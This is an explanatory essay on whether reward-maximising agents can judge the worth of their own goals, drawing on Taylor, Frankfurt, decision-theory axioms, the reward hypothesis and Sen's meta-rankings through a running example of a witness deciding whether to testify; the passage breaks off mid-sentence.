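# Can reward-maximising agents judge the worth of their own goals?

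## What is the difference between wanting a goal more and judging it worthier?

Economists and computer scientists often describe an agent by a function that assigns numbers to outcomes. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a company or a program. The theory predicts or recommends the choices that make the expected number as high as possible. This description fits much of human choice. But people also reject some of their own desires as base, even when no other desire is stronger, and the description does not obviously cover this. Whether an agent built to maximise a number could reject its own goals in the same way is a question for moral philosophy, decision theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards.

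Suppose a woman has seen documents proving that her employer falsified its accounts, and a court is trying the case. If she testifies truthfully, she will probably lose her job and most of her friends at work. Nobody knows what she saw, so she could also keep quiet and go on living in comfort. She wants the truth to come out, but she also wants her comfort. One way to decide is to compare the strength of the two desires, measured by what she would give up or risk for each. She does this and finds that her desire for comfort is considerably stronger.

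Then she considers her desire for comfort and judges it cowardly. The desire is as strong as before, but she now thinks it is a low motive that she ought not to act on, however strong it is. She may still keep quiet, since people do act on desires they despise. Judging a desire unworthy is therefore different from being less moved by it.

### Weak and strong evaluation

Charles Taylor (1976), in *Responsibility for Self*, named the two things the witness did. In weak evaluation, a thing counts as good simply because the agent desires it. The agent still reflects, like Taylor's hungry man who puts off lunch so that he can both swim and eat, but he rejects an option only because circumstances prevent him from having everything. Taylor calls someone who decides only in this way a "simple weigher". The witness was a simple weigher as long as she compared what she would risk for truth and for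 comfort. If her employer had promised to keep her on whatever she said, that conflict would have disappeared.

In strong evaluation, the agent also judges the desires themselves as higher or lower, noble or base, courageous or cowardly, and desiring something is no longer enough to make it good. Taylor imagines refusing a cowardly act that strongly tempts him. He refuses because the act is base, and would do so even if it didn't interfere with anything else he wanted at that moment. He admits that the case can be redescribed as a conflict between two desires, since he also aspires to a courageous life. But no change in circumstances would let him satisfy both, because resisting the impulse to flee is part of living courageously. The terms are linked in a similar way, since nobody can understand "courage" without understanding "cowardice". By comparison, a person can know the pleasure of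 eating without ever having swum.

As a rough test for the witness, we can imagine removing, one at a time, the other bad consequences silence might have for her: the risk of discovery, the bad nights, losing her sister's good opinion. We can also imagine that somebody else will prove the fraud anyway, so her wish for the truth to come out is met. A simple weigher would then have no reason to testify, but a strong evaluator may still have one, because keeping quiet out of fear can be cowardly even when it has no bad consequences for her.

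Judging a goal worthier and wanting it more can lead to the same choice. Taylor describes a man struggling with overeating who might refuse cake because he sees his appetite as degrading, or because he decides the cake isn't worth the cholesterol, the weight and the lost pleasures. Taylor's opponents hold that the first reason is a confused version of the second, and he argues against them at length.

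*Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (Meijer 2018) traces the term "strong evaluation" through forty years of Taylor's writing. By 1989 Taylor had made explicit that strong evaluations are valid independently of our desires, inclinations and choices, and offer standards for judging them. In Meijer's example, a bather on a beach picks vanilla ice cream over strawberry because she feels like it, then drops it to save a drowning child because she sees a life as worthier than a treat. The same person makes some choices with a view to worth and others without it. Meijer therefore argues that the philosopher Owen Flanagan misreads Taylor when he takes him to be sorting people into two types and objects that nobody fits either one. Worth need not be moral, since Taylor allows that a vocabulary of higher and lower can be aesthetic.

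### Desires about desires

Taylor built on Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt defines a first-order desire as a desire to do or not to do something. The witness has two, to speak and to stay silent. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain desire. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients better. He doesn't want to take it, and may even make sure that he can't. He therefore has a genuine second-order desire without wanting to change what he does.

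A person has a second-order volition when he wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act, not merely to have that desire. The witness has one if she wants her desire to tell the truth to be the one she acts on.

Frankfurt calls an agent a "wanton" if it has first-order desires but no second-order volitions. He compares two drug addicts who have the same craving and always give in to it. One hates his addiction and wants his desire to abstain to win. The other, the wanton, may also feel pulled both ways, but he has no view about which desire should win. Frankfurt counts all non-human animals and very young children as wantons. A wanton can reason well, delay pleasure and plan carefully to get what he wants, but he never asks whether his desires are desirable. Skill in planning is therefore no evidence that an agent has second-order volitions.

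A second-order volition need not be a strong evaluation. Frankfurt notes that these volitions express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences, and that a person may form them on no particular basis. If the witness wants her desire for comfort to lose merely because the indecision gives her headaches, she has a second-order volition but makes only a weak evaluation. Meijer describes Taylor's main change to Frankfurt's theory as a move from the desirability of desires to their worthiness. A model in which an agent has preferences about its own preferences captures Frankfurt's second-order volitions, but it takes a further argument to show that it also captures Taylor's strong evaluations.

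### What the numbers in a utility function mean

Decision theory starts from preferences between outcomes and between gambles on outcomes. A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers and preferred gambles have higher expected numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found the conditions under which such a function can represent an agent's preferences, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) restates them as four axioms. Before any talk of cowardice, the witness ranks four outcomes from best to worst: she testifies and still keeps her job; she keeps quiet and keeps it; she testifies and loses it; she keeps quiet and still loses it.

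Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two gambles or judge them equally good. Judging them equally good is different from having no view, which the axiom forbids. Some philosophers think that values such as justice and mercy can't be compared in this way. Transitivity requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C.

Under the independence axiom, if she prefers comfortable silence to costly testimony, she must also prefer a 30% chance of the silence to a 30% chance of the testimony when the remaining 70% brings the same outcome in both gambles. Bowling and colleagues mention that this axiom made early readers doubt the whole theory. Continuity requires that, for any outcome between a better and a worse one, some gamble on the better and the worse is exactly as good to her as the middle one. A person who would accept no risk of a particular outcome, however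 small, can break this rule.

Preferences have a utility function if and only if they satisfy the four axioms. The utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Continuity also lets us measure her preferences. We assign 0 to her worst outcome and 100 to her best, then ask for the lowest chance of the best, with the worst as the alternative, that she would accept in exchange for comfortable silence. If she says 80%, silence has a utility of 80. If she says 60% for costly testimony, testimony has a utility of 60.

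| Outcome | Scale A | Scale B (twice A, minus 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Testifies, keeps her job | 100 | 150 |
| Keeps quiet, keeps her job | 80 | 110 |
| Testifies, loses her job | 60 | 70 |
| Keeps quiet, loses her job | 0 | −50 |

Both columns describe the same woman. Her preferences determine the function except for its scale and zero point, which are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. It is therefore meaningless to call silence a third better than costly testimony, because 80 is a third more than 60, but on scale B the figures are 110 and 70. Ratios between differences are the same on both scales. The step from costly testimony up to comfortable silence equals the step from comfortable silence up to testimony without cost, with each step being 20 on one scale and 40 on the other. The step from the worst outcome up to costly testimony is three times as large as either.

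These ratios correspond to gambles that she would accept, which is what strength of preference means in the theory. Bowling and colleagues show that preferring A to B by the same amount as C to D means being indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C. The witness, for example, is indifferent between keeping quiet and testifying with a coin toss to decide whether she loses her job (half of 60 plus half of 100 makes 80).

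Her judgement that silence would be cowardly appears nowhere in the table. If it leads her to prefer testifying, despite the harm to herself, over staying comfortably silent, a new table can describe her new preferences correctly. But the same table would also describe a woman who testifies out of a grudge against her employer, if both women would accept the same gambles. This doesn't settle whether a richer model could represent the judgement, for instance in a second ranking or in a fuller description of the outcomes.

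### Reward, return and policy

Reinforcement learning splits the score into steps. Its standard setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward, the number that the agent receives at each step. The name "Markov" stands for an assumption that Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, spell out: the present state contains everything from the past that bears on the next reward and the next state. A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation, possibly at random with set probabilities. The return is the total reward that the agent collects. In a discounted return later rewards count for less, by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

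return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose an artificial agent faces the witness's choice, and each step lasts a year. Its designer sets the reward for keeping quiet at 5 every year. The reward for testifying is −10 in the first year and 6 every year after that. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, silence has a return of 50 and testimony 44, so an agent that maximises its return keeps quiet. With γ at 0.95, the returns are 100 and 104, and the agent testifies because later years now carry more weight. Cowardice plays no part in the calculation, and in Taylor's terms both choices are weak evaluations.

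In 2004 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the field, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal that the agent receives. If the hypothesis is true without restriction, a reward function must be able to express even the goal of acting only on worthy desires.

Bowling and colleagues work out what goals have to be like for the hypothesis to hold, rather than accepting or rejecting it as it stands. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories (finite sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles on histories. The hypothesis holds for a goal if some reward function, with some discount, ranks all policies in the same order as the goal does. The four axioms alone are enough for this, but only in a trivial way, because the reward for a step can be defined as the amount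 by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. An agent would generally need to remember its entire past to compute such a reward. Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference, to get a reward that depends only on the latest step.

The fifth axiom concerns what happens to a preference when the same step comes before both options. Let A and B be two possible futures, and t a step that comes first in either case. The preference for "t, then A" over "t, then B" must be γ(t) times as strong as the preference for A over B. The factor γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on t only, whatever A and B may be. Strength has the same meaning as before, so the axiom is at bottom a demand about which gambles the agent finds equally good. If the factor is 1, for example, and the agent has an even chance of each of two futures, it does not care which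 of them the extra step delays. Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when their utility function unrolls step by step:

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here h is the rest of the history. The formula is again the discounted return, with a discount that may vary from step to step.

The fifth axiom excludes cases such as an oath. When a witness swears to tell the whole truth, her preference for speaking over silence might become three times as strong, while her preference for tea over coffee in the break stays the same. The axiom requires the strength of preference to change by the same factor for both pairs of futures. A designer can avoid this conflict by having the record of every later step show whether she is under oath, so that silence under oath and ordinary silence become different steps with different rewards. However, the designer must then know beforehand that oaths matter.

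Abel and colleagues conclude from the theorem that anyone who writes down a reward function forces the goal to obey the five axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate for the goal. They also remark that preferences are only one language for describing goals. Bowling and colleagues assume that a goal is a set of preferences, and establish which preferences a reward can express. A follower of Taylor would dispute that assumption, since on Taylor's view the witness's judgement is about what her preferences are worth.

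### Planner, reward-seeker and trained policy

Writers on AI use "reward-maximising" and "utility-maximising" for systems that work in quite different ways. One is a planner with an explicit utility function in its program. It predicts the outcome of each plan, computes the expected utility and carries out the plan with the highest. A navigation program that looks for the fastest route is a simple example. An engineer can read the planner's objective, and a sufficiently capable planner might read it too. If the function assigns high utility to the truth coming out in court, forging a report that it has come out doesn't raise a plan's expected utility, as long as the planner can foresee that the report is false.

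A reward-seeker acts to raise the signal it expects to receive. Abel and colleagues quote the standard textbook, by Sutton and Andrew Barto, in which a reinforcement learning agent "is always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". For an agent that literally fits this description, the forged report is as good as the truth if it brings the same signal.

A trained policy is different again. Training adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely, but afterwards the policy can run with no reward signal. In the formal definition that Bowling and colleagues use, a policy takes the agent's past observations and actions as input, but not reward, and outputs probabilities of actions. Calling such a system reward-maximising therefore describes how it was trained and leaves open what it pursues now, if anything. Similarly, a guard dog may have been trained with biscuits,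 but that doesn't show that it barks at a burglar to get one. Language models trained with rewards are trained policies. Training may also have taught a policy to plan or to seek reward, so more than one of these descriptions can fit the same system, and only evidence about that system will show which ones do.

Bowling and colleagues distinguish goals that an agent itself holds from goals that a designer holds and wants another agent to pursue, and their analysis covers both. The distinction matters a great deal when an agent judges its own goals, because a designer's reward function may specify a goal that the trained policy doesn't represent anywhere. An agent that criticised that function would then be criticising its designer's goal, and perhaps not its own.

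The judgement the witness made in a moment therefore raises three separate questions for an artificial agent. Can the agent's formalism express that one goal is baser than another, when its numbers represent how strongly the agent prefers things? Can the agent assess its objective by any standard other than that objective, as the witness judged her wish for comfort by the standard of courage? If it concluded that its goal was base, would it act differently, or would it carry on like the addict who hates the drug and takes it?

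## Is worth anything more than another preference?

The witness called her desire for comfort cowardly. A sceptic could reply that she has only noticed another desire, not to be a coward, and that she weighs it against the others. If that is right, a utility function leaves nothing out, and an agent that weighs preferences can already do everything she did. Taylor rejected the sceptic's view with several arguments, some stronger than others.

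### Taylor's case for a difference in kind

Taylor's two marks of strong evaluation are that desiring a thing doesn't make it good and that options can conflict because of what they mean. *Silne wartościowania i problem tożsamości ludzkiej* (Barnat, 2013), a Polish article on strong evaluation and human identity, borrows a case that illustrates both. Jan is tormenting his cat because he feels like it. If he stops because he is hungry, one desire has replaced another, and he could go back to the cat after lunch. But if he stops because he sees how vile his motive is, he couldn't resolve the conflict by tormenting the cat later, because living decently partly consists in not doing such things.

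Taylor also claims that a simple weigher cannot articulate why one option is higher than another. A man who prefers a holiday in the mountains to one by the sea can mention the exercise and the views, but in the end he can only report that he feels more like going to the mountains. The witness can use contrasts such as brave and cowardly or prudent and timid, and other people can dispute how she applies them. Suppose her brother argues that silence would be prudent because she has two children to feed. She answers that she could find another job within months and that the children are an excuse. One of them may be wrong, and if he convinces her, she will change her verdict on silence.

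In *Strong Evaluations and Personal Identity*, Laitinen defines strong evaluations as stable preferences that respond to the value of the options and can therefore be mistaken. A weak evaluation can't be mistaken, because it gives its object the only value the object has. Laitinen is explaining Taylor's view sympathetically, yet he calls both kinds of evaluation preferences. On his account, the sceptic is right that the witness has one more preference, and the disagreement is about whether a preference can rest on anything other than a desire.

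In *Responsibility for Self*, Taylor argues against the idea that people create worth by choosing. He discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young Frenchman who must either stay with his mother or leave her to fight the German occupation. Sartre thought that no standard could settle the matter and that the young man just had to choose. Taylor replies that he faces a dilemma only because both claims bind him before he chooses. If his choice had created them, he could escape the dilemma by dropping one. This is a good argument against Sartre, but it is weaker against the sceptic, who never held that people choose their desires. The sceptic can accept that the young man cannot drop his love for his mother at will, because people cannot drop desires such as thirst at will either.

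Another argument comes closer to the sceptic's position. As Meijer presents it, a person who wakes up preferring strawberry ice cream to vanilla has no reason to mind the change, but somebody who suddenly stopped caring whether people drown could not dismiss it so easily, and others would find him frightening. Taylor once asked an interviewer whether anyone would want to stop caring about people being tortured. He concludes that we can't understand ourselves clearly without accepting that we ought to have such concerns. The example supports Taylor's description of how people think, since they do treat some of their preferences as ones they ought to keep, but it doesn't show that they are right. The sceptic can reply that anyone who wants people not to drown has an obvious reason to want to go on caring, since he will rescue fewer of them if he stops.

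### Must every person be a strong evaluator?

Taylor also makes the larger claim that nobody could be a full human agent without strong evaluation. As Barnat reconstructs the argument, people know who they are through commitments that give them a sense of what is worth doing. A person who loses all of these commitments has an identity crisis, which is painful and frightening. Losing ordinary preferences would not be disorienting in this way, so identity must rest on strong evaluations. Taylor calls this a transcendental argument, one that starts from something nobody can doubt and works back to the conditions that make it possible.

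The philosopher Owen Flanagan answered with counterexamples, three of which Barnat discusses. The first is the many characters in Tolstoy's novels who are good, simple people and lack the language to reflect on their motives. The second is a professional athlete who has lived for sporting success, without any ethical aim, and feels a terrible emptiness when his career ends. The third is a hedonist who lives for pleasure and knows quite well who he is. Flanagan thinks they all have identities but none is a strong evaluator in Taylor's sense.

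Barnat replies that Tolstoy's characters don't need a theory of what makes some things higher than others. They need only a sense that some things are, and they have it. Flanagan also quotes Taylor as saying that the strong evaluator has a language for comparing options, but the quotation doesn't support Flanagan's reading. Ruth Abbey, another interpreter of Taylor, points out that in the next sentence Taylor makes strong evaluation a condition of being articulate, rather than the reverse. The athlete and the hedonist also judge worth, which need not be moral. The athlete saw a life of discipline and competition as finer than an ordinary life, and the hedonist distinguishes a fulfilled life from a wasted one.

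These replies rescue the claim by making it very broad. Flanagan had already objected that, on a broad reading, a snob convinced that her clothes or social class are superior is a strong evaluator too. Meijer accepts this. But Barnat infers from the athlete's crisis that sport must have had a special worth for him, and if a crisis is enough to prove strong evaluation, no crisis could count against the theory. The chapter *Human agents as strong evaluators*, which defends Taylor, concedes that his transcendental argument may seem to make "heavy weather of a simple point", namely that the parts of life that presuppose strong evaluation would be impossible without it.

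Flanagan therefore has the stronger argument, but this exchange doesn't settle whether worth is a kind of preference. For that question, it is enough that some people sometimes judge their desires as the witness did. Barnat himself is not fully convinced by Taylor and suggests giving more weight to how strongly people commit to their goals and less to what the goals are worth. This would bring the account closer to the sceptic's view, because a preference can also be a strong commitment.

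Part of the difficulty is that Taylor uses the term "strong evaluation" for different things. Meijer finds that Taylor first used it to describe what is distinctive about human agents, then, in 1989, to describe what moral experience is like, and by 2011 to support the claim that "there is supposed to be a truth of the matter" behind such evaluations. Taylor connects these claims deliberately, but Meijer considers the connections undeveloped, especially where they concern what exists. In 1994 Taylor regretted the word "evaluation" because it suggests that evaluating a thing gives it its value. A sceptic can accept that people experience some goals as higher and still deny that the experience tracks anything. Barnat proposes leaving the status of values open and assuming only that they don't reduce to individual preferences, but the sceptic rejects that assumption.

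Laitinen finds a further ambiguity in the notion of weak evaluation, which he calls "a mixed bag". Taylor's examples are an exhilarating holiday in the north and a relaxing one in the south. Laitinen points out that exhilaration and relaxation are worth something whether or not the traveller thinks so. Two weeks wiggling one's toes in the mud of a nearby wasteland would have no value, and nobody could understand wanting such a holiday. Many choices that look like mere liking would then be responses to small values, and would differ from strong evaluations only in degree. This supports Taylor's view that desiring something is not enough to make it good, but it blurs his distinction between weak and strong evaluation.

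### The Humean reply

The sceptic's position goes back to David Hume, who argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He distinguished violent passions from calm ones, such as general benevolence, which cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason. A calm passion can still be strong, and Hume described strength of mind as calm passions prevailing over violent ones.

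On this view, the witness has a settled aversion to being ruled by fear. The aversion is less noticeable than the fear but lasts longer, and it concerns her motives rather than her job. This explains why she still condemns her silence on a night when the fear is stronger, and why she would condemn it even if keeping quiet had no other bad consequences.

Paul Johnston, one of the critics Meijer discusses, adds that a desire can itself serve as a standard for other desires. Someone who wants to be famous can judge her other desires by whether they help or hinder that goal. She may think of fame as an independent standard, or as a goal that her upbringing happened to give her. Meijer objects that Johnston treats all goals as preferences from the outset and never engages with Taylor's appeal to experience. That is fair, but Taylor's appeal doesn't refute Johnston either, since a preference can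 feel like a demand from outside. Johnston's example shows that one desire can provide a standard for judging others, which supports the Humeans.

Taylor replies that utilitarians, who hold that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness, rely on the distinction between higher and lower desires that they reject, because they treat sympathy as something everyone ought to feel. This reply applies only to people who recommend a way of life. It doesn't apply to a Humean who merely describes how agents choose or an economist who writes down a consumer's utility function, since neither recommends anything.

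A preference can be calm and stable without being a judgement of worth. A woman may calmly prefer tea to coffee for fifty years without thinking coffee unworthy. A desire about another desire is not sufficient either, since the witness may want her indecision to end because it gives her headaches. (Gary Watson raised a similar difficulty for Frankfurt.) The Humean has to add that the witness would feel ashamed if she gave in, would blame another person for doing the same, and would resist losing the aversion. All of this is ordinary psychology, so a Humean can include it.

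A Humean account has more difficulty allowing for error. A Humean can call the witness mistaken if her aversion would disappear once she knew all the facts. But a man whose parents taught him that politeness to servants is degrading might know every relevant fact and still feel degraded when he is polite to them. Taylor can say that he is wrong about what is degrading. The Humean can say that other people condemn his attitude, and that he might come to condemn it too, but not that he is wrong by any standard beyond somebody's attitudes. Whether this is a defect in the Humean account depends on whether such standards exist, and neither side has proved its answer.

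Some philosophers reduce in the opposite direction and hold that desires are evaluations. Grzankowski's *A Puzzle for Evaluation Theories of Desire* distinguishes two versions of this view and raises a puzzle for both. In the first, to desire something is to believe that it is good. In the second, it is for the thing to seem good. If either were true, the simple weigher would already be comparing evaluations. The witness fits the second version more easily, because comfort may still seem good to her after she has judged it not worth having, just as a straight stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. But that description still separates how attractive comfort seems from what she concludes about it, so it preserves the contrast Taylor wanted.

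### Writing cowardice into the outcome

The Humean reply has a formal counterpart, which moral philosophers call consequentialising. Douglas Portmore's *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007) describes the method: whatever a moral theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right also becomes relevant to how the outcomes rank. If a theory forbids lying, the outcome of a lie includes the fact that somebody lied. James Dreier's *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993) lets each agent have a separate ranking, so a person may rank her own lie as worse than two lies by strangers. The witness needs her own ranking too, because she wants to avoid being a coward herself, not to reduce the total amount of cowardice in the courtroom.

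Before she thought about cowardice, keeping quiet and keeping her job had a utility of 80. Testifying had a utility of 60 if she lost her job and 100 if she kept it. If she has a 90% chance of losing her job by testifying, the expected utility of testifying is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 100 = 64, so she keeps quiet.

Now we split silence into two outcomes according to her motive. She might keep quiet to spare an innocent colleague whom the trial would ruin, or out of cowardice. Silence for the colleague's sake still has a value of 80, but she loses 50 if she keeps quiet out of cowardice.

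| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Testifies, keeps her job | 100 |
| Keeps quiet to spare a colleague, keeps her job | 80 |
| Testifies, loses her job | 60 |
| Keeps quiet out of cowardice, keeps her job | 30 |

If she would keep quiet out of fear, silence has a utility of 30 and testifying has 64, so she testifies. If she would keep quiet for her colleague's sake, silence has a utility of 80, so she keeps quiet. Any penalty for cowardly silence above 16, the difference between 80 and 64, makes her testify. The function also covers the case in which she despises her motive and acts on it anyway. With a penalty of 10, cowardly silence has a utility of 70, so she keeps quiet although she would rather have had a better motive.

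This is a clear success for the Humean side. The earlier table left out her judgement only because its outcomes were too coarse, and a finer table can represent her avoidance of cowardice. But the finer table represents that avoidance in the same units as her salary. Suppose her employer, without knowing what she saw, promises a bonus to all staff who keep their jobs, which adds 60 to each outcome in which she keeps hers. Cowardly silence now has a utility of 90 and testifying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 160 = 70, so she keeps quiet. She may still think that silence with a bonus is exactly as base as silence without one. But the utility function has only one number for each outcome, so when the number for cowardly silence rises from 30 to 90, the function cannot separately record that her opinion of the act is unchanged.

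Another difficulty, on which Taylor's side has the advantage, is that an option can be base without being worse than the alternatives. If testifying would betray a friend and silence would help a swindler, the witness may judge both options base. A utility function can give both low numbers, but because its zero point is arbitrary, "low" only means lower than other outcomes. Campbell Brown makes a related point in *Consequentialize This* (2011), arguing that not every moral theory fits the recipe. Theories that allow moral dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong, do not fit, because a maximiser choosing from a finite list always has at least one option that nothing beats. A modeller could supplement the utility function with a threshold below which outcomes count as base, but the agent's choices between gambles would not determine where to put it.

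### What finer descriptions cost

The philosopher John Broome examined the redescription of outcomes in *Weighing Goods* (1991). In one of his examples, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between home and the mountains, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences run in a circle, so no utility function can represent them.

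The circle disappears if staying at home after refusing Rome and staying at home after refusing the mountains count as different outcomes. Maurice then has a consistent ranking, from best to worst: home after refusing Rome, Rome, the mountains, home after refusing the mountains. This seems a reasonable account of him. However, a theorist could remove the circle from anybody's preferences in the same way, and then no preferences could violate the axiom of transitivity.

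The trick works for almost any behaviour, because we can assign a utility of 1 to every complete history in which an agent does what it actually does, and 0 to every other history. A man who buys a vase every morning and smashes it every evening maximises this function, and so does a man who does the opposite of whatever he decided the day before. A function that we can fit to any behaviour after the event does not explain why the behaviour occurred. We could have fitted one to the witness equally well if she had kept quiet.

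Broome's remedy is to treat outcomes as different only if the difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might be such a difference, but having refused the mountains on a Tuesday presumably is not. The axioms then rule out some preferences again, but this relies on a judgement about what a person may rationally prefer, which her preferences alone cannot provide. A strict Humean, who thinks that people can rationally prefer anything, cannot use the remedy. This favours Taylor, since the theory of utility needs a standard for preferences if it is to rule anything out.

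A more modest Humean remedy is to fix the list of relevant features in advance and keep their weights constant. If cowardice lowers the witness's utility by 50 in court, it should also lower it by 50 on a train where a man is bullying another passenger. The model then predicts that she will step in unless the danger lowers her utility by more than that. If she looks out of the window instead, the prediction has failed, and no one may save it by inventing a new outcome. The charge of emptiness therefore applies to unlimited redescription, not to every utility function that mentions cowardice.

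But somebody has to decide which acts on the train count as cowardly. Keeping quiet in a courtroom and looking out of a train window share no physical feature that would identify them as cowardly. Whoever builds the model has to understand cowardice and apply the idea to new cases, which is the skill Taylor attributes to strong evaluators. The finished function contains the builder's judgments about the listed cases, so an agent can use it without having the skill.

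Measurement also becomes harder. The theory requires the witness to rank gambles in which cowardly silence is one of the prizes. But if a coin toss decides that she will keep quiet, her silence is due to the coin rather than cowardice, and it isn't clear that the gamble makes sense. Broome noticed that fine descriptions of outcomes lead to preferences that no actual choice could reveal. Maurice, for instance, can never choose between his two ways of staying at home, because each belongs to a different choice. The evidence for such preferences must come from what people say and think, so the numbers lose part of their advantage over talk of worth, which was that we could infer them from choices.

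### Two witnesses who choose alike

Suppose two women, Ruth and Clara, saw the same documents, and the table of utilities above fits both. Ruth testifies because she judges that silence would be cowardly, which is a strong evaluation. Clara makes no such evaluation and testifies because she knows from experience that she sleeps badly for months after giving in to fear.

A Humean can reply that the table is too short. If both women are offered a harmless pill that guarantees sound sleep, Clara takes it and keeps quiet, while Ruth testifies as before. Once the table distinguishes silence with the pill from silence without it, the two women's functions differ. In this case their different motives would lead them to different choices, and a richer function can represent that difference.

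We can make Clara more like Ruth by giving her a brute aversion to acting out of cowardice, like some people's aversion to liver. The sleeping pill then doesn't tempt her, but a different pill would remove the aversion itself. Clara gladly takes that one, as someone who dislikes liver might be glad to start liking it, and then keeps quiet without discomfort. Ruth refuses it because she thinks it would make her a coward who no longer minded being one. Her refusal expresses a preference about her own preferences, and a utility function can include that preference if the outcomes specify which preferences she ends up with.

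Finally, suppose Clara also has an equally brute aversion to taking that pill, and to anything else that Ruth would refuse. Now the two women agree in every possible choice, and their utility functions will match however finely we describe the outcomes. But Ruth still has a reason for testifying, which she can state, defend against her brother and give up if he shows that it is a bad one. If Clara's aversion faded after the same conversation, she would have no grounds for calling the change a correction. This difference doesn't matter for predicting what the women will do in court, but it does matter for judging whether either of them has good grounds for testifying. Their utility functions can't show that, because a justified judgement and a mere quirk get the same number if they have the same effect on choice.

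## Can worth be written as a ranking of one's own preferences?

When Ruth refused the pill that would have stopped her minding cowardice, she expressed a preference about her own preferences. The oldest formal proposal for representing worth uses such preferences. It adds a second level to decision theory, where the agent ranks its first-level preferences, and a desire counts as worthy if it ranks high there. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the economist Amartya Sen each developed a version in the 1970s.

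### Jeffrey's smoker

Jeffrey's *Preference among Preferences* was the first article in The Journal of Philosophy's double issue *Preference and Probability* (1974). In Jeffrey's decision theory, an agent ranks propositions by how much it would like them to be true. "I smoke" is a proposition, and so is "I prefer smoking to abstaining", so a person can rank propositions of the second sort too. Jeffrey's smoker prefers smoking to abstaining, but he would prefer to have the opposite preference. If ">" means that he prefers what stands on the left, we can write:

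smoking > abstaining

(abstaining > smoking) > (smoking > abstaining)

The two lines are consistent because the first compares two things the smoker could do and the second compares two conditions he could be in. Together they describe Frankfurt's unwilling addict in terms of decision theory. Like Frankfurt's second-order volitions, they don't show whether the smoker despises his dependence or only dislikes its consequences.

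### Sen's ranking of rankings

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, arrived at the second level by criticising economists for using one ordering to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her opinion of what she ought to do and her actual choices. Sen thought that anyone who had no use for these distinctions would be a fool, "decked in the glory of his one all-purpose preference ordering".

Sen also distinguished two ways of caring about other people, sympathy and commitment, in a passage that the blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes. If knowing about torture makes someone sick, her concern is sympathy, because her own welfare suffers. If the knowledge doesn't make her feel worse off, but she thinks the torture is wrong and is ready to act to stop it, her concern is commitment. Commitment can lead her to choose something that makes her worse off, so her choices no longer reveal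 her welfare.

The economist John Harsanyi had already given each person two orderings, an ethical one based on impersonal considerations and a subjective one. Sen argued that two orderings were not enough, because someone may make sacrifices for her neighbourhood or social class, which is neither impartial nor self-interested. We also need degrees of morality, since one ordering can be more moral than a second but less moral than a third. He therefore proposed a meta-ranking, which ranks complete orderings of the available actions.

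Suppose the witness has a third option, which is to send the documents to the court anonymously. She would run a small risk of discovery, and the documents would count for less than her sworn testimony. A retired colleague lost his savings in the fraud, and thinking about him makes her miserable. Sending the documents would probably get him some of the money back. She can now order her three options in at least three ways.

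| Ordering | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Keep quiet | Send the letter | Testify |
| Self-interest with sympathy | Send the letter | Keep quiet | Testify |
| Duty | Testify | Send the letter | Keep quiet |

The second ordering still serves her own welfare, since she puts the letter first because her colleague's relief would also be a relief to her. Her meta-ranking puts duty at the top, sympathy next and comfort at the bottom, but she acts on comfort and keeps quiet. The meta-ranking also implies that acting from sympathy would be an improvement, though it would fall short of duty.

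In his own illustration, Sen ranks the ordering behind a person's actual choices second, below the most moral ordering and above self-interest with sympathy. The witness would fit this illustration if she ranked sending the letter first, testifying second and silence last. She would then send the letter, as she would from sympathy alone, unless the court refused anonymous documents. In that case she would testify, whereas from sympathy alone she would keep quiet.

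Three options have six possible orderings without ties, and ten options have 3,628,800, so nobody ranks all the orderings. Sen expected most meta-rankings to have gaps. He accepted that his proposal needs more evidence than economists usually collect, because watching what people do reveals at most the ordering they act on. The rest must come from introspection and conversation. Silva-Leander (2011), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, formalised part of Sen's criticism and explored alternatives to the axiom economists use to infer preferences from choices.

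A meta-ranking need not concern worth. Sen suggested using meta-rankings for political priorities, class interests and wishes such as "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more", and he even used them to measure strength of preference without gambles. Suppose the witness's own welfare is best served by the letter, then silence, then testimony. She now sets morality aside and ranks the same orderings as before by how closely they resemble this one. If she finds that swapping the letter and silence changes the ordering less than swapping silence and testimony, then the welfare gap between the letter and silence is smaller than the gap between silence and testimony. An agent could therefore record judgements of worth in a meta-ranking, but whether it does depends on the standard it ranks by.

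### How two levels become one function

Suppose the witness can influence which ordering moves her, for instance by spending more time with people she admires. A full description of how things turn out for her then has two parts, the outcome x and the ordering p that moves her. We can write the pair as (x, p). If her preferences between gambles on such pairs satisfy the four axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives her a single utility function U(x, p). Nothing more is needed for the proof, since the theorem doesn't restrict what may count as an outcome. One such function for the witness could look like this:

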